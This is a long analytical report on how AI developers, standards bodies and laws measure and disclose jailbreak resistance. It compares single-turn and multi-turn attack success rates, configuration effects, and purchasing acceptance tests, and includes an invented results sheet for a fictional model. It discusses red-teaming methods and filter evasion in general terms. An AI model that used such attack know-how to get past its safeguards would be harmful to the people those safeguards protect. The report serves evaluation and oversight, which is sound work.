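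Even specialists sometimes have to guess what the tests in a system card measure. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, says only what the jailbreak evaluations "appear to be". In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi complains that OpenAI doesn't say exactly what one of the tests in an earlier card measures. The problem isn't limited to OpenAI. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which proposes a more systematic way to describe potential attackers, finds that it is often unclear how evaluators carry out misuse assessments.

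Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show why developers should report both kinds of test. The model gave undesirable replies to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. Readers who saw only one of these results would conclude either that safety had slipped or that it hadn't changed, depending on which one they saw.

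### Comparisons with a developer's own earlier model

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives safety results as increases or decreases from an earlier model. Without the starting level, a reader can't tell how safe either model is. A developer that cuts its model's rate of harmful replies from 60% to 50% would report a ten-point improvement. Another that cuts the rate from 3% to 2% would report a one-point improvement, although its model is far safer. Developers can prevent this misreading by printing both rates, as OpenAI did with 59% and 91.5%.

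OpenAI ran both models on its own cyber tests, so the two rates don't show how rival models such as Claude or Gemini would perform. Nobody can make that comparison without access to the same tests.

The improvement may also look too large if the test contains attacks that people collected because they had worked on the older model. For example, 100 attacks might each succeed half the time on both an old and a new model. A tester tries each one once on the old model and keeps the 50 that worked. About 25 of those 50 will succeed on the new model, so the success rate appears to fall from 100% to 50% even though both models are equally vulnerable to these attacks. Running the same 50 attacks on the old model again would also give a rate of about 50%.

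OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* uses challenging requests taken partly from human red-teaming and real use of its products. These sources are valuable because they show what people actually tried. A reader should still check that the developer reran the older model on the same set. If the set includes attacks selected because they succeeded on that older model, even a rerun can favour the newer one, because the selection targeted the older model's particular weaknesses.

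Changes to a test can also make results hard to compare over time. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI discovered that its earlier refusal results had used only the English prompts. It published corrected multilingual results for Grok 4.1 and warned that they weren't directly comparable with the old ones. Without that warning, readers might have attributed any decline to the model rather than to the harder test. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a more routine change, an update to its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to reflect new threats. Such updates keep a test relevant, but developers need to rerun an older model on the new version to show a trend.

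### Cisco's claim about model cards

Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate fell 45 points with reasoning mode on. In its summary of the closed-model study, Cisco wrote that it knew of no public benchmark or model card that captured configuration-driven variation "of this magnitude". Help Net Security left out the size and reported that "this kind" of variation didn't appear on any benchmark or card the researchers had reviewed.

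The press version is wrong as a general statement about model cards. Developers had published safety results by configuration at least four times before Cisco's study came out in May 2026. Two of these, the cards for Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4.1 described above, give results by reasoning mode. The other two are from xAI: the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which covers the versions for software developers and for the web, and the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025).

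| Model | Setting | Published difference |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Refusal policy in the system prompt | Far more harmful requests refused with the policy |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Reasoning off, then on | Harmless replies: 98.45%, then 99.06% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Reasoning off, then on | AgentHarm tasks answered: 10%, then 8% |
| Grok 4.1 | Reasoning off, then on | AgentHarm tasks answered: 4%, then 14% |

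Anthropic's difference is only 0.61 percentage points, but the share of replies that weren't harmless fell from 1.55% to 0.94%, a cut of about 39%. Anthropic published margins of ±0.46 and ±0.36 points. If these are 95% half-widths and the two sets of results are independent, the margin on the difference is √(0.46² + 0.36²), or 0.58 points, so the difference only just exceeds its margin.

Cisco's own version of the claim, which includes the wording about magnitude, holds up better. The largest reasoning-mode difference in the table is ten points, less than a quarter of the one Cisco measured, and it comes from agent tasks without a jailbreak. None of the four results covers multi-turn attacks. The system-prompt effect for Grok 4 comes closest to contradicting Cisco's claim, because xAI describes it as large, but it concerns a different setting and single requests.

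The most direct check on Cisco's claim would be xAI's documentation for the model that Cisco tested. Microsoft's model catalogue page *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* refers customers to an xAI model card for that configuration. Any multi-turn results in that card would be more relevant to Cisco's claim than results for the ordinary Grok 4.1, which is a different model.

The Grok 4.1 card is also not good evidence against Cisco's measurements. xAI reports 2% for jailbreaks in Thinking mode, far below Cisco's single-turn rate of 23.98% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on, but the models, prompts and judges differed. xAI also used its production system prompt, while Cisco tested the bare model.

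Conley and Chang call Anthropic's Risk Reports a step towards fuller disclosure, but object that the reports focus on catastrophic capabilities and lack detailed results for single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Anthropic published some of what they wanted in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in Cisco's study. The card has a section on multi-turn testing and includes harder single-turn tests alongside the standard ones.

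Anthropic has since reported that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better, in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, than it did through the API without a system prompt. This is further evidence that safety depends on configuration, and it supports Conley and Chang's broader recommendation that developers document the effects of such settings.

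### The documented model and the one a customer gets

Anthropic found some declines in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and addressed them largely by updating the claude.ai system prompt. API customers don't automatically get that prompt, so a business that builds its own chat product on these models would need to write and test its own instructions.

Resellers may add their own safeguards. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, Microsoft's version has a safety prompt that customers can't switch off. Microsoft still advises customers to run their own evaluations before using the model in production. xAI's published rates may be too high or too low for this version, because Microsoft's prompt differs from the one xAI used.

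Some safeguards depend on the account. OpenAI trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk. If an evaluator's account is flagged halfway through a test, the attack success rate may fall even though the attacks haven't changed. Evaluators should report results from new and flagged accounts in separate rows and record when any flag or restriction took effect.

When a model's filters block a request, a different model may answer it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2's filters block a request, Opus 4.8 answers if the subject is cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it is biology. If the answer contains harmful help, the product has failed, even though Fable didn't write it. By contrast, xAI, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, states in its Grok 4.6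 card that it never falls back to other models, and that its results apply to the final deployed version unless it says otherwise.

Outside testers often work with a model before its release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that third parties received an early version for red-teaming and other tests. Their findings could have helped xAI improve the final model, but tests of an early version don't measure the released one, so developers should say which results come from the released version.

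### Reasons for publishing less

Successful prompts, transcripts and the exact rules of a filter could help attackers, so developers have a strong reason to withhold them. That risk is a weak reason to withhold the attempt budget, the turn limit, the judge's error rates or a confidence interval, because attackers can't learn how to write an attack from these.

Publishing rates by subject is harder to justify, because it can help attackers. When xAI published that its biology filter missed 20% of requests with a prompt injection, it told attackers that the filter was worth trying to get around. But attackers can learn this by experiment, often cheaply, as FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 showed. The figure is more useful to customers, who can use it to decide whether to add their own filter. A developer that discovers a serious weakness can fix it before publishing the old and new rates together.

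Safeguards also change after release, so a published rate may soon be out of date. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and would refine them later. The filters in Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than those in Fable 5.1, and Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. The drop in blocks can't establish this on its own, because a filter could block fewer requests by letting through more harmless ones or by missing more attacks. Attack success rates for each version, measured with the same attacks, would be direct evidence for the claim if they were similar.

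Dates and version numbers solve most of this problem. Google's index gives the date of each card's last update. Anthropic listed its corrections in the Opus 4.6 card, including a change in one web-browsing score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The same practice would work for safety results. Buyers should save a dated copy of any card they rely on.

Developers may also report less about a test because it has become too easy. Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to 98.76% of Anthropic's standard requests, which left little room for improvement. OpenAI added more difficult "challenge" tests to its standard set for a similar reason. A developer that replaces a saturated test should say so and publish one last result for it. Otherwise, readers won't know whether the developer dropped the test because it was too easy or because the new score was embarrassing. Saturation on single prompts is also a reason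 to publish more multi-turn results, since Cisco's rates for conversations still differed widely between models.

None of these reasons explains why a developer would publish nothing when a model launches. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in late March 2025. xAI also released Grok 4 without one, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Both companies later published cards, but customers choosing a model in the first weeks had no official attack results to read.

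## What laws, standards and buyers require

The EU AI Act and California's law on frontier models both require developers of the most capable models to assess certain risks, but neither specifies what kinds of attack to test. A developer can therefore leave the turn limit and the attempt budget out of a system card without breaking either law. Technical standards are more specific, but they are binding only if a law or contract adopts them.

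### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It covers a chatbot built on a large language model only if the chatbot has a high-risk use.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Its examples of attacks include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which would cover many jailbreaks. It is less clear whether a paying customer who talks a model out of a refusal counts as an unauthorised third party.

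Article 15 requires resilience but doesn't mention testing. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they define beforehand. A provider could choose an attack success rate as one of these metrics but doesn't have to.

Article 15 requires providers to tell customers, in the instructions for use, how accurate a system is, and Article 13 adds the level of robustness and cybersecurity that they tested. Neither article specifies how to express that level, so a provider might comply without giving an attack success rate or an attempt budget. Article 15 leaves measurement to later work, which the Commission must "encourage, as appropriate". Until there is an accepted method, two providers can declare levels of robustness that nobody can compare.

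Most of these duties don't apply yet. Conley and Chang give December 2027 as the starting date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect in July 2026, set the date at 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 55 matters more for the models in this field. It has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes as the most advanced or impactful ones. Unlike Article 15, it explicitly requires "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The clause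 doesn't require providers to publish the results, and it gives buyers no right to see them.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, one of the introductory notes to the Act, providers should evaluate a model before they first place it on the market, and the testing may be internal or independent. This applies whether the provider offers the model alone or inside a product. A recital helps to interpret the law but creates no separate obligation.

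Article 55 also requires evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". For jailbreaks, being standardised and being state of the art can conflict. The best-known standardised protocols, such as HarmBench and AILuminate, use single prompts, while researchers who study strong attackers increasingly use adaptive conversations. A developer that ran only a stored list of prompts could argue that it followed a standard protocol, and a regulator could answer that the protocol no longer reflected the state of the art.

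In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. also find shortcomings in both articles and try to bring the Act's legal terms closer to those of machine-learning research. They wrote partly for the people drafting harmonised standards. A provider that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers, so the standards may eventually settle what the articles leave open.

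Providers of general-purpose models can use the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. The code binds only companies that sign it, and others must show compliance another way. It calls for safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. It also calls for evaluations that match the effort of realistic attackers and the conditions in which people will use the model, including its tools. These provisions come closer to a rule about test configuration than anything in Article 55, but they don't specify a number of turns or attempts.

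### American law and federal guidance

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

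The law requires developers to explain their own methods but doesn't prescribe a jailbreak test. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A bank that wants to know how easily users can get a model to write fraudulent letters will probably find nothing about it in these summaries. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027.

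California's SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish summaries of some of their safety results, but a summary can comply without giving attack success rates. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* says developers have no obligation to publish their safety results, which is fair for attack success rates but too broad for companies covered by SB 53. At the federal level, the centre reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to adopt a voluntary scheme by 1 August.

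Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary too. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts the EU's binding duties with the American preference for voluntary guidance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sorts an organisation's work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Conley and Chang report that the framework and its Generative AI Profile call for adversarial testing under Measure. They add that the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which they date to December 2025 and call forthcoming, links AI risk management to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

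Companies can claim to follow NIST's framework after very different amounts of testing. A buyer should ask which tests a company ran under the framework's Measure function.

### Guidance on evaluating safeguards

Several bodies have written guidance specifically about misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, sets out a voluntary five-step method for developers in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

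1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, preferably with the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. These may block harmful behaviour, keep dangerous users out, or keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. It gathers evidence, such as red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should either collect some of this evidence or assess it.
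4. It plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes a justification that others can criticise.

The institute accepts both static and adaptive evidence, and its summary of the method gives no limit on turns or attempts. In its example of the first step, a developer turns a policy that forbids cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying them out. No test can prove complete prevention, so the requirement becomes testable only if the developer specifies the attacker's skill and budget and the rate of successful attacks it would tolerate.

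The research organisation GovAI deals more directly with configuration. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations, grouped under four principles:

- **Comparability (recommendations 1 and 2):** developers should use shared benchmarks, with results by category of biological risk and the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. They should also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do afterwards.
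- **Deployment (3):** developers should report on each major deployment configuration, "not once per model".
- **Change over time (4 and 5):** developers should specify how safeguards will become stricter as a model offers more help with biology, and how new findings will change their assessment.
- **Legitimate science (6 and 7):** as models become more capable, developers should give vetted researchers special access, with extra oversight if they relax the model's restrictions.

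The third recommendation would have exposed a difference like the one between Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning, if the developer had treated the two modes as separate configurations. It also covers customers who get the same model through different platforms with different filters. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations focus on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine evidence from all three. Like any combined score, a level would be useful for setting a minimum but could hide which layer was weak.

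In *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how model reports describe tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard is meant to show readers what a test measured, how evaluators ran it and how the results affected decisions. It was not written for tests of safeguards, but jailbreak reports could include the same information.

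### A minimum standard that leaves out adaptive attacks

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard showing universal jailbreaks on two of four leading models. Under the standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that "no known or readily discoverable instance of these jailbreaks can reliably elicit operational compliance". The standard covers cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties.

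Timm and colleagues base the standard on defences that several developers already use in production. A developer that fails has therefore left out protection that its competitors have shown to be practical, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Basing the standard on existing defences also answers the common objection that safety requirements demand technology that doesn't exist.

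Version 1.0 allows attacks to combine several techniques and to include scripted follow-up messages. It excludes any method that repeatedly queries the target and changes the attack in response, and leaves these methods to future versions. A language model may rewrite a prompt once without seeing the target's reply, because that is still a static attack.

The standard's definition doesn't put a number on "reliably". The leaderboard counts an attack as reliable if it works on more than 75% of the requests in a domain, but a purchaser might reasonably consider 60% of weapons requests enough to matter. Anyone who puts the standard into a contract should include the threshold as well.

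### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons takes a different approach. Its jailbreak benchmark measures how much an attack worsens a model's behaviour, where FAR.AI sets a minimum. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without an attack − safe-response rate under attack

In the newest version, 1.0, the average gap is the 7.57-point rise in unsafe replies under attack.

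A model can have a small gap between its rates of unsafe replies to plain requests and to attacks and still be unsafe. Suppose one model gives unsafe replies to 2% of plain requests and 10% of attacks, while another gives them to 30% and 33%. The first is much safer in both conditions, but its gap is 8 points and the second's is 3. A contract that set only a maximum gap could rule out the safer model and allow the other. Maple and colleagues recommend reading the gap alongside the baseline and the model's capability scores.

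MLCommons also grades models relative to a reference model, except for "Excellent", which requires at most 0.1% unsafe replies. A model is "Good" if its rate of unsafe replies is between half and one and a half times the reference model's. A model that gives unsafe replies 14% of the time would be "Good" if the reference model's rate were 10%, but only "Fair" if it were 5%. Buyers therefore need the percentage as well as the grade.

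The benchmark also defines a successful attack, which most of the other instruments do not. Judges give each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. For nine of the 11 hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe. This includes replies that condemn a crime but explain how to commit it, and replies that praise a crime but offer no help. The resulting rate can therefore be higher than one that counts only replies giving practical help.

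Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies and agreed more on the final verdict (reliability 0.88) than on the scores behind it for acceptability (0.54) and practical help (0.63). One person labelled each of the remaining replies in the set of 859 used to check the automated judge. Maple and colleagues say the judge's error rate is still above their target. They are withholding each model's results for individual hazards until they can publish them with margins of error.

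This caution limits what a buyer can learn. A chemistry company, for example, can't look up which models resist requests about weapons. Version 1.0 also covers only open-weight systems, so it has no results for the closed products that many businesses buy.

MLCommons presents the benchmark as support for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* explains that the test produces records for auditors, and that the Resilience Gap can feed into the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor accepted the vendor's process for managing AI, and doesn't give the attack success rate of any model.

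### Whether the frameworks leave the form of attack open

Conley and Chang claim that the NIST documents and Article 15 don't require separate results for single-turn and multi-turn attacks or for each family of attack, or the number of attempts behind each result.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it fixes about the attack or configuration |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Nothing about turns, attempts or settings |
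| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, in no particular form |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Realistic attackers and conditions of use |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Nothing; developers describe their own methods |
| NIST framework and profiles | Nobody | Adversarial testing; no form, according to Conley and Chang |
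| UK five-step method | Nobody | The developer names the attackers it has in mind |
| GovAI's recommendations | Nobody | Separate reports for each major configuration |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Nobody | Static attacks, with scripted follow-ups allowed |
| MLCommons benchmark 1.0 | Nobody | One prompt and one reply, with the same settings with and without the attack |

The claim is correct for Article 15, but Conley and Chang overstate the article by describing it as requiring tests when it requires resilience. They also leave out Article 55, which is more relevant to the models they studied. Including it would have strengthened their case, because it requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify what form the testing should take.

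The claim doesn't apply to technical standards. The FAR.AI and MLCommons standards both specify the form of attack, but exclude the adaptive conversations that Conley and Chang consider most important. A government that adopted either standard unchanged would make jailbreak results more comparable, but its required test would omit adaptive multi-turn attacks.

### What buyers ask for and what vendors ask in return

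Public buyers can require information that the law doesn't. In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to obtain documents including the vendor's acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card when they buy language models. The memorandum mainly concerns truthfulness and ideological neutrality. An agency that asks only for a card will receive whatever attack results the developer chose to include.

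Conley and Chang suggest that purchasing rules should make vendors disclose both single-turn and multi-turn rates. If a vendor refuses, the buyer should commission an independent multi-turn test before approving the model. This is sensible, but the two rates will be comparable only if the buyer also asks for the requests, attempt budgets and judges used to measure them.

Their proposed warning sign would work less well as a contract term. They recommend a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, in either direction. In their study, this rule flags eight of the fifteen models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. It would not flag a model with rates of 75% and 85%. A buyer can use the difference to detect that one test missed something, but a contract needs limits on the rates themselves.

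FAR.AI wants governments to use its standard in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes it as a requirement for public purchasing, a way to direct limited testing budgets, and a reference point for international coordination. The standard gives a simple result, which is an advantage when setting a minimum for purchases, but buyers can't use it to choose between two models that both pass. MLCommons also lists informing purchasers among the purposes of its benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum's severity scale is still a draft and isn't ready for use in contracts.

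Vendors' terms can prevent customers from checking a published attack success rate. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy forbids customers from deliberately bypassing its guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, without its authorisation. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals forbid bypassing its safety measures. A company that runs a few hundred jailbreak attempts on a model it pays for may therefore breach its contract or lose its account. Buyers should get written permission before they test, covering the accounts, dates and kinds of harm involved.

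Some licences and terms of use restrict what a tester may publish. Under MLCommons' policy, a provider of an open-weight model can decline publication only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibit benchmarking. None of the providers in version 1.0 did so. A buyer who plans to share results with other customers should check for such a clause before paying for a test.

People who find a jailbreak without permission to test the model are in a worse position than those who have it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix them once they know about them. If researchers keep quiet for fear of losing access, developers learn less and published attack success rates look better than they should.

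Vendors also leave some safeguards to their customers. For consumer-facing uses in fields such as law and healthcare, Anthropic's policy requires the business to have a qualified person review the model's output and to disclose that it uses AI. Microsoft advises customers to run their own evaluations of Grok 4.1 Fast, which is hard to do if a contract forbids realistic attacks. Permission to test and responsibility for safeguards should therefore be negotiated together.

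### How specific the rules should be

Supporters of specific rules can argue that system cards are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own tests. A general duty to test is also hard to enforce. If a developer reports a 3% attack success rate on single prompts, a regulator who considers that testing inadequate has to prove that adequate testing requires something else. A rule that required multi-turn tests, with a stated number of attempts, would define adequate testing in advance.

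Officials also make worse decisions without agreed criteria. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how government officials improvised and raised their concerns informally when they feared people could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable. Developers have reason to dislike this too, because they can't prepare for a test that officials invent after a model is finished.

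Opponents can reply that legislators would probably have chosen the wrong test. In 2024, HarmBench was the obvious candidate, and it used one prompt and one reply. A law based on it might still have required that format in 2026, and developers would have spent their effort on passing it. Public tests also lose value once developers can train on them. Maple and colleagues cite an analysis that found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. A secret test like MLCommons' avoids this problem but is awkward to use in law, because a company that fails will want to see the evidence. MLCommons' answer is to let authorised auditors examine the full records.

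Standards would not necessarily change faster. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the harmonised standards weren't ready, and MLCommons planned version 1.0 of its benchmark for the first quarter of 2026 but published it in October. Frequent revision also makes results harder to compare. The average Resilience Gap was 19.81 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed. To track progress, a regulator would have to run the old version alongside the new one.

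Standards bodies also depend on the companies they assess. The contributors to MLCommons' benchmark include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which make models. These employees know the subject well, and the benchmark reports unflattering results. Still, a law that automatically adopted each new version of the benchmark would let employees of regulated companies help decide what those companies must do.

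Separating rules about reporting from rules about attacks would narrow the disagreement. A law could require developers to publish certain facts with any safety rate they advertise: how many turns and attempts the attack had, whether it adapted, who judged the results, how uncertain the rate is and which configuration was tested. Readers need these facts whatever the attack, and the list changes slowly. The law could leave attack techniques to standards, so that it wouldn't commit anyone to the methods of a particular year.

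If a rule only requires reporting, a developer could comply by honestly describing a weak test. Readers would at least see that the test used one stored prompt per request. For ordinary harms, that may be enough to let customers and competitors put pressure on the developer. For weapons and serious cyberattacks it probably isn't, because the people at risk aren't the customers. For those harms, a regulator has good reason to require a minimum that includes adaptive conversations, to cite a dated edition of a standard, and to review that choice on a fixed schedule. Neither FAR.AI's version 1.0 nor MLCommons' could serve as that standard yet, because both leave out adaptive attacks.

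## Filling in a results sheet and using it in a purchase

The facts a buyer needs about a jailbreak test fit on one page, but developers rarely publish them together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviewed nine public documents from developers of leading models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Official guidance doesn't supply a form for reporting them either. The best-practice document for evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out safeguard testing, including automated refusal tests.

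### The sheet

The sheet below is for Larch 2, an invented model that a bank is considering for a customer-service assistant. All the figures are invented too. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals that treat each request as a cluster.

| Larch 2 (invented) | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 200, all about fraud | The same 200 |
| Attacker | A program that rewrites its prompt after each refusal | The same program, continuing the conversation |
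| Turn limit | 1 message | 5 messages, no rewinds |
| Attempt budget per request | 10 prompts | 2 conversations |
| Messages per request | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 40 of 2,000: 2.0% (0.9% to 3.1%) | 60 of 400: 15.0% (10.8% to 19.2%) |
| Requests broken within the budget | 18 of 200: 9.0% (5.8% to 13.8%) | 44 of 200: 22.0% (16.8% to 28.2%) |
| Judge's false alarms | People read all 54 flagged attempts and rejected 14 | People read all 71 flagged attempts and rejected 11 |
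| Judge's misses | People read 500 unflagged attempts and found 1 success | People read 200 unflagged attempts and found 5 successes |
| Control: requests broken on a model with known weak safeguards | 150 of 200 | 176 of 200 |

| Shared conditions | |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | The replies together give specific, accurate help that a fraudster could use |
| Configuration | Version of 28 October 2026; default reasoning level; no system prompt; temperature 1.0; no tools; provider's filters on |
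| Test dates | 9 to 13 November 2026 |
| Harmful requests sent plainly, ten times each | 4 of 200 broken: 2.0% (0.8% to 5.0%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 15 of 250: 6.0% (3.7% to 9.7%) |

Each configuration needs its own sheet. It should include a row for the definition of success because testers often leave it out. *What Counts as Attack Success?* reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that many took their criteria from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating them.

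People checked every success that the judge recorded, so the rates already exclude false alarms, but they don't include the successes that the judge missed. At five misses per 200 unflagged conversations, all 329 unflagged conversations would contain about eight, which would raise the multi-turn rate from 15.0% to about 17%. The same calculation raises the single-turn rate only to 2.2%.

The row for plain requests follows *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, which recommends sending the unmodified requests with the same settings and the same number of replies as the attack. Repetition alone broke four requests on Larch 2, while the attacking program broke 18 with the same number of prompts, so most of the program's success came from rewriting the requests.

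The control row shows whether the attacks work. Without it, a low rate could mean a strong model or a weak attacker. The row matters most when an expert searches for a jailbreak and finds nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* counts such a search as a single trial, however many messages the expert sends, because each message depends on the ones before it. Suppose the expert's method breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. The search then fails on 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptably safe ones, so one failed search cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the method instead breaks 85% of acceptably safe models, the factor is only 1.5 (15% ÷ 10%).

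### Two honest headlines

The same sheet can produce two very different headlines, both accurate. Larch 2's developer could write "Larch 2 resists 98% of jailbreak attempts", while a company selling filters could write "Attackers get Larch 2 to help with 22% of fraud requests".

The second failure rate is 11 times the first, for two reasons. Counting requests broken within ten prompts, instead of single attempts, raises the rate from 2.0% to 9.0%. Switching from separate prompts to conversations, with the same ten messages, raises it from 9.0% to 22.0%, and only this increase is evidence about the effect of conversations.

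A headline useful to a buyer would be longer: "With ten messages per request, an automated attacker got help with 9% of fraud requests through separate prompts and 22% through conversations." The 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points even if the analyst ignores the pairing, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

### Cisco's three practices

Conley and Chang end their study of closed models with three practices for developers and buyers:

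1. Publish the attack success rate for each of five families of multi-turn attack with every model release.
2. Hold a release for review if the rate worsens by more than 3 points in any high-risk slice, meaning one of the three weakest attack templates or the three weakest content types.
3. Review any model by hand if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

Cisco says the practices need no new tools and fit into existing purchasing procedures. The first practice is sound and takes little extra work because the tester already has the data, but it divides the results into small groups. If a model's 466 multi-turn attacks divide evenly among five families, each family has about 93, and the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 25% extends almost 9 points in each direction before any correction for clustering. Conley and Chang left out a sixth family because it had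 too few attacks per model.

Rates by family are also comparable only if testers define the families the same way. MLCommons (2026) warns that outsiders struggle to validate results when a category is abstract or mixes different mechanisms. Its taxonomy of single-turn attacks sorts them by how they work, not by the harm they lead to.

Noise would often trigger the 3-point rule. In a slice of 100 prompts, where a rate of 30% has a half-width of 9 points, the measured rate will rise by more than 3 points about 29% of the time if the true rate stays at 30% and the results are independent. Testing both releases on the same prompts lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 19%, assuming the correlation of 0.63 from the earlier paired example. But the rule applies to six slices, and if they were independent, at least one would give a false alarm in about 71% of unchanged releases.

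The same rule also misses real declines. If the true rate in an unpaired slice of 100 rose from 30% to 35%, the rule would flag the change only about 59% of the time. Cutting false alarms to 5% per slice would take roughly 1,300 prompts in each slice, and Cisco's whole single-turn test had 2,006. Watching the slices that looked worst last time can also hide a real decline, because some of them looked bad by chance and will improve on their own.

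A developer can keep the 3-point threshold as a signal to run the slice again with more prompts, and delay the release only if the interval for the combined difference lies above zero. The developer has to fix the number of extra prompts beforehand, or it could stop as soon as the results suit it.

The 15-point rule depends only on the gap between the two rates, not on how high they are, so Larch 2 passes with a gap of 13 points, whether the buyer counts attempts or requests. The rule worked fairly well in Cisco's data, because the seven models that passed all had multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 16.20%. But the simpler rule of reviewing any model with either rate above 20% would have flagged the same eight models, and would also flag a model that is equally weak in both tests. The 20% limit fits these models because it was chosen after their results were known, so a buyer should set a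 limit that suits the possible harm.

### An acceptance test

Suppose the bank will accept an assistant only if it can be 95% confident that attackers succeed in fewer than 5% of their conversations with it. The bank has to choose the 5% limit itself, because no statistical method can supply it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the responsible authority should publicly fix the tolerable failure rate before any technical testing, so that everyone knows how much risk the certificate allows. A buyer should also fix its limit before testing, because it might otherwise move the limit after seeing the result.

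The simplest test allows no successful attacks. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance that attacks would all fail in *n* independent conversations would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. A model therefore passes if it gives no harmful help in 59 conversations.

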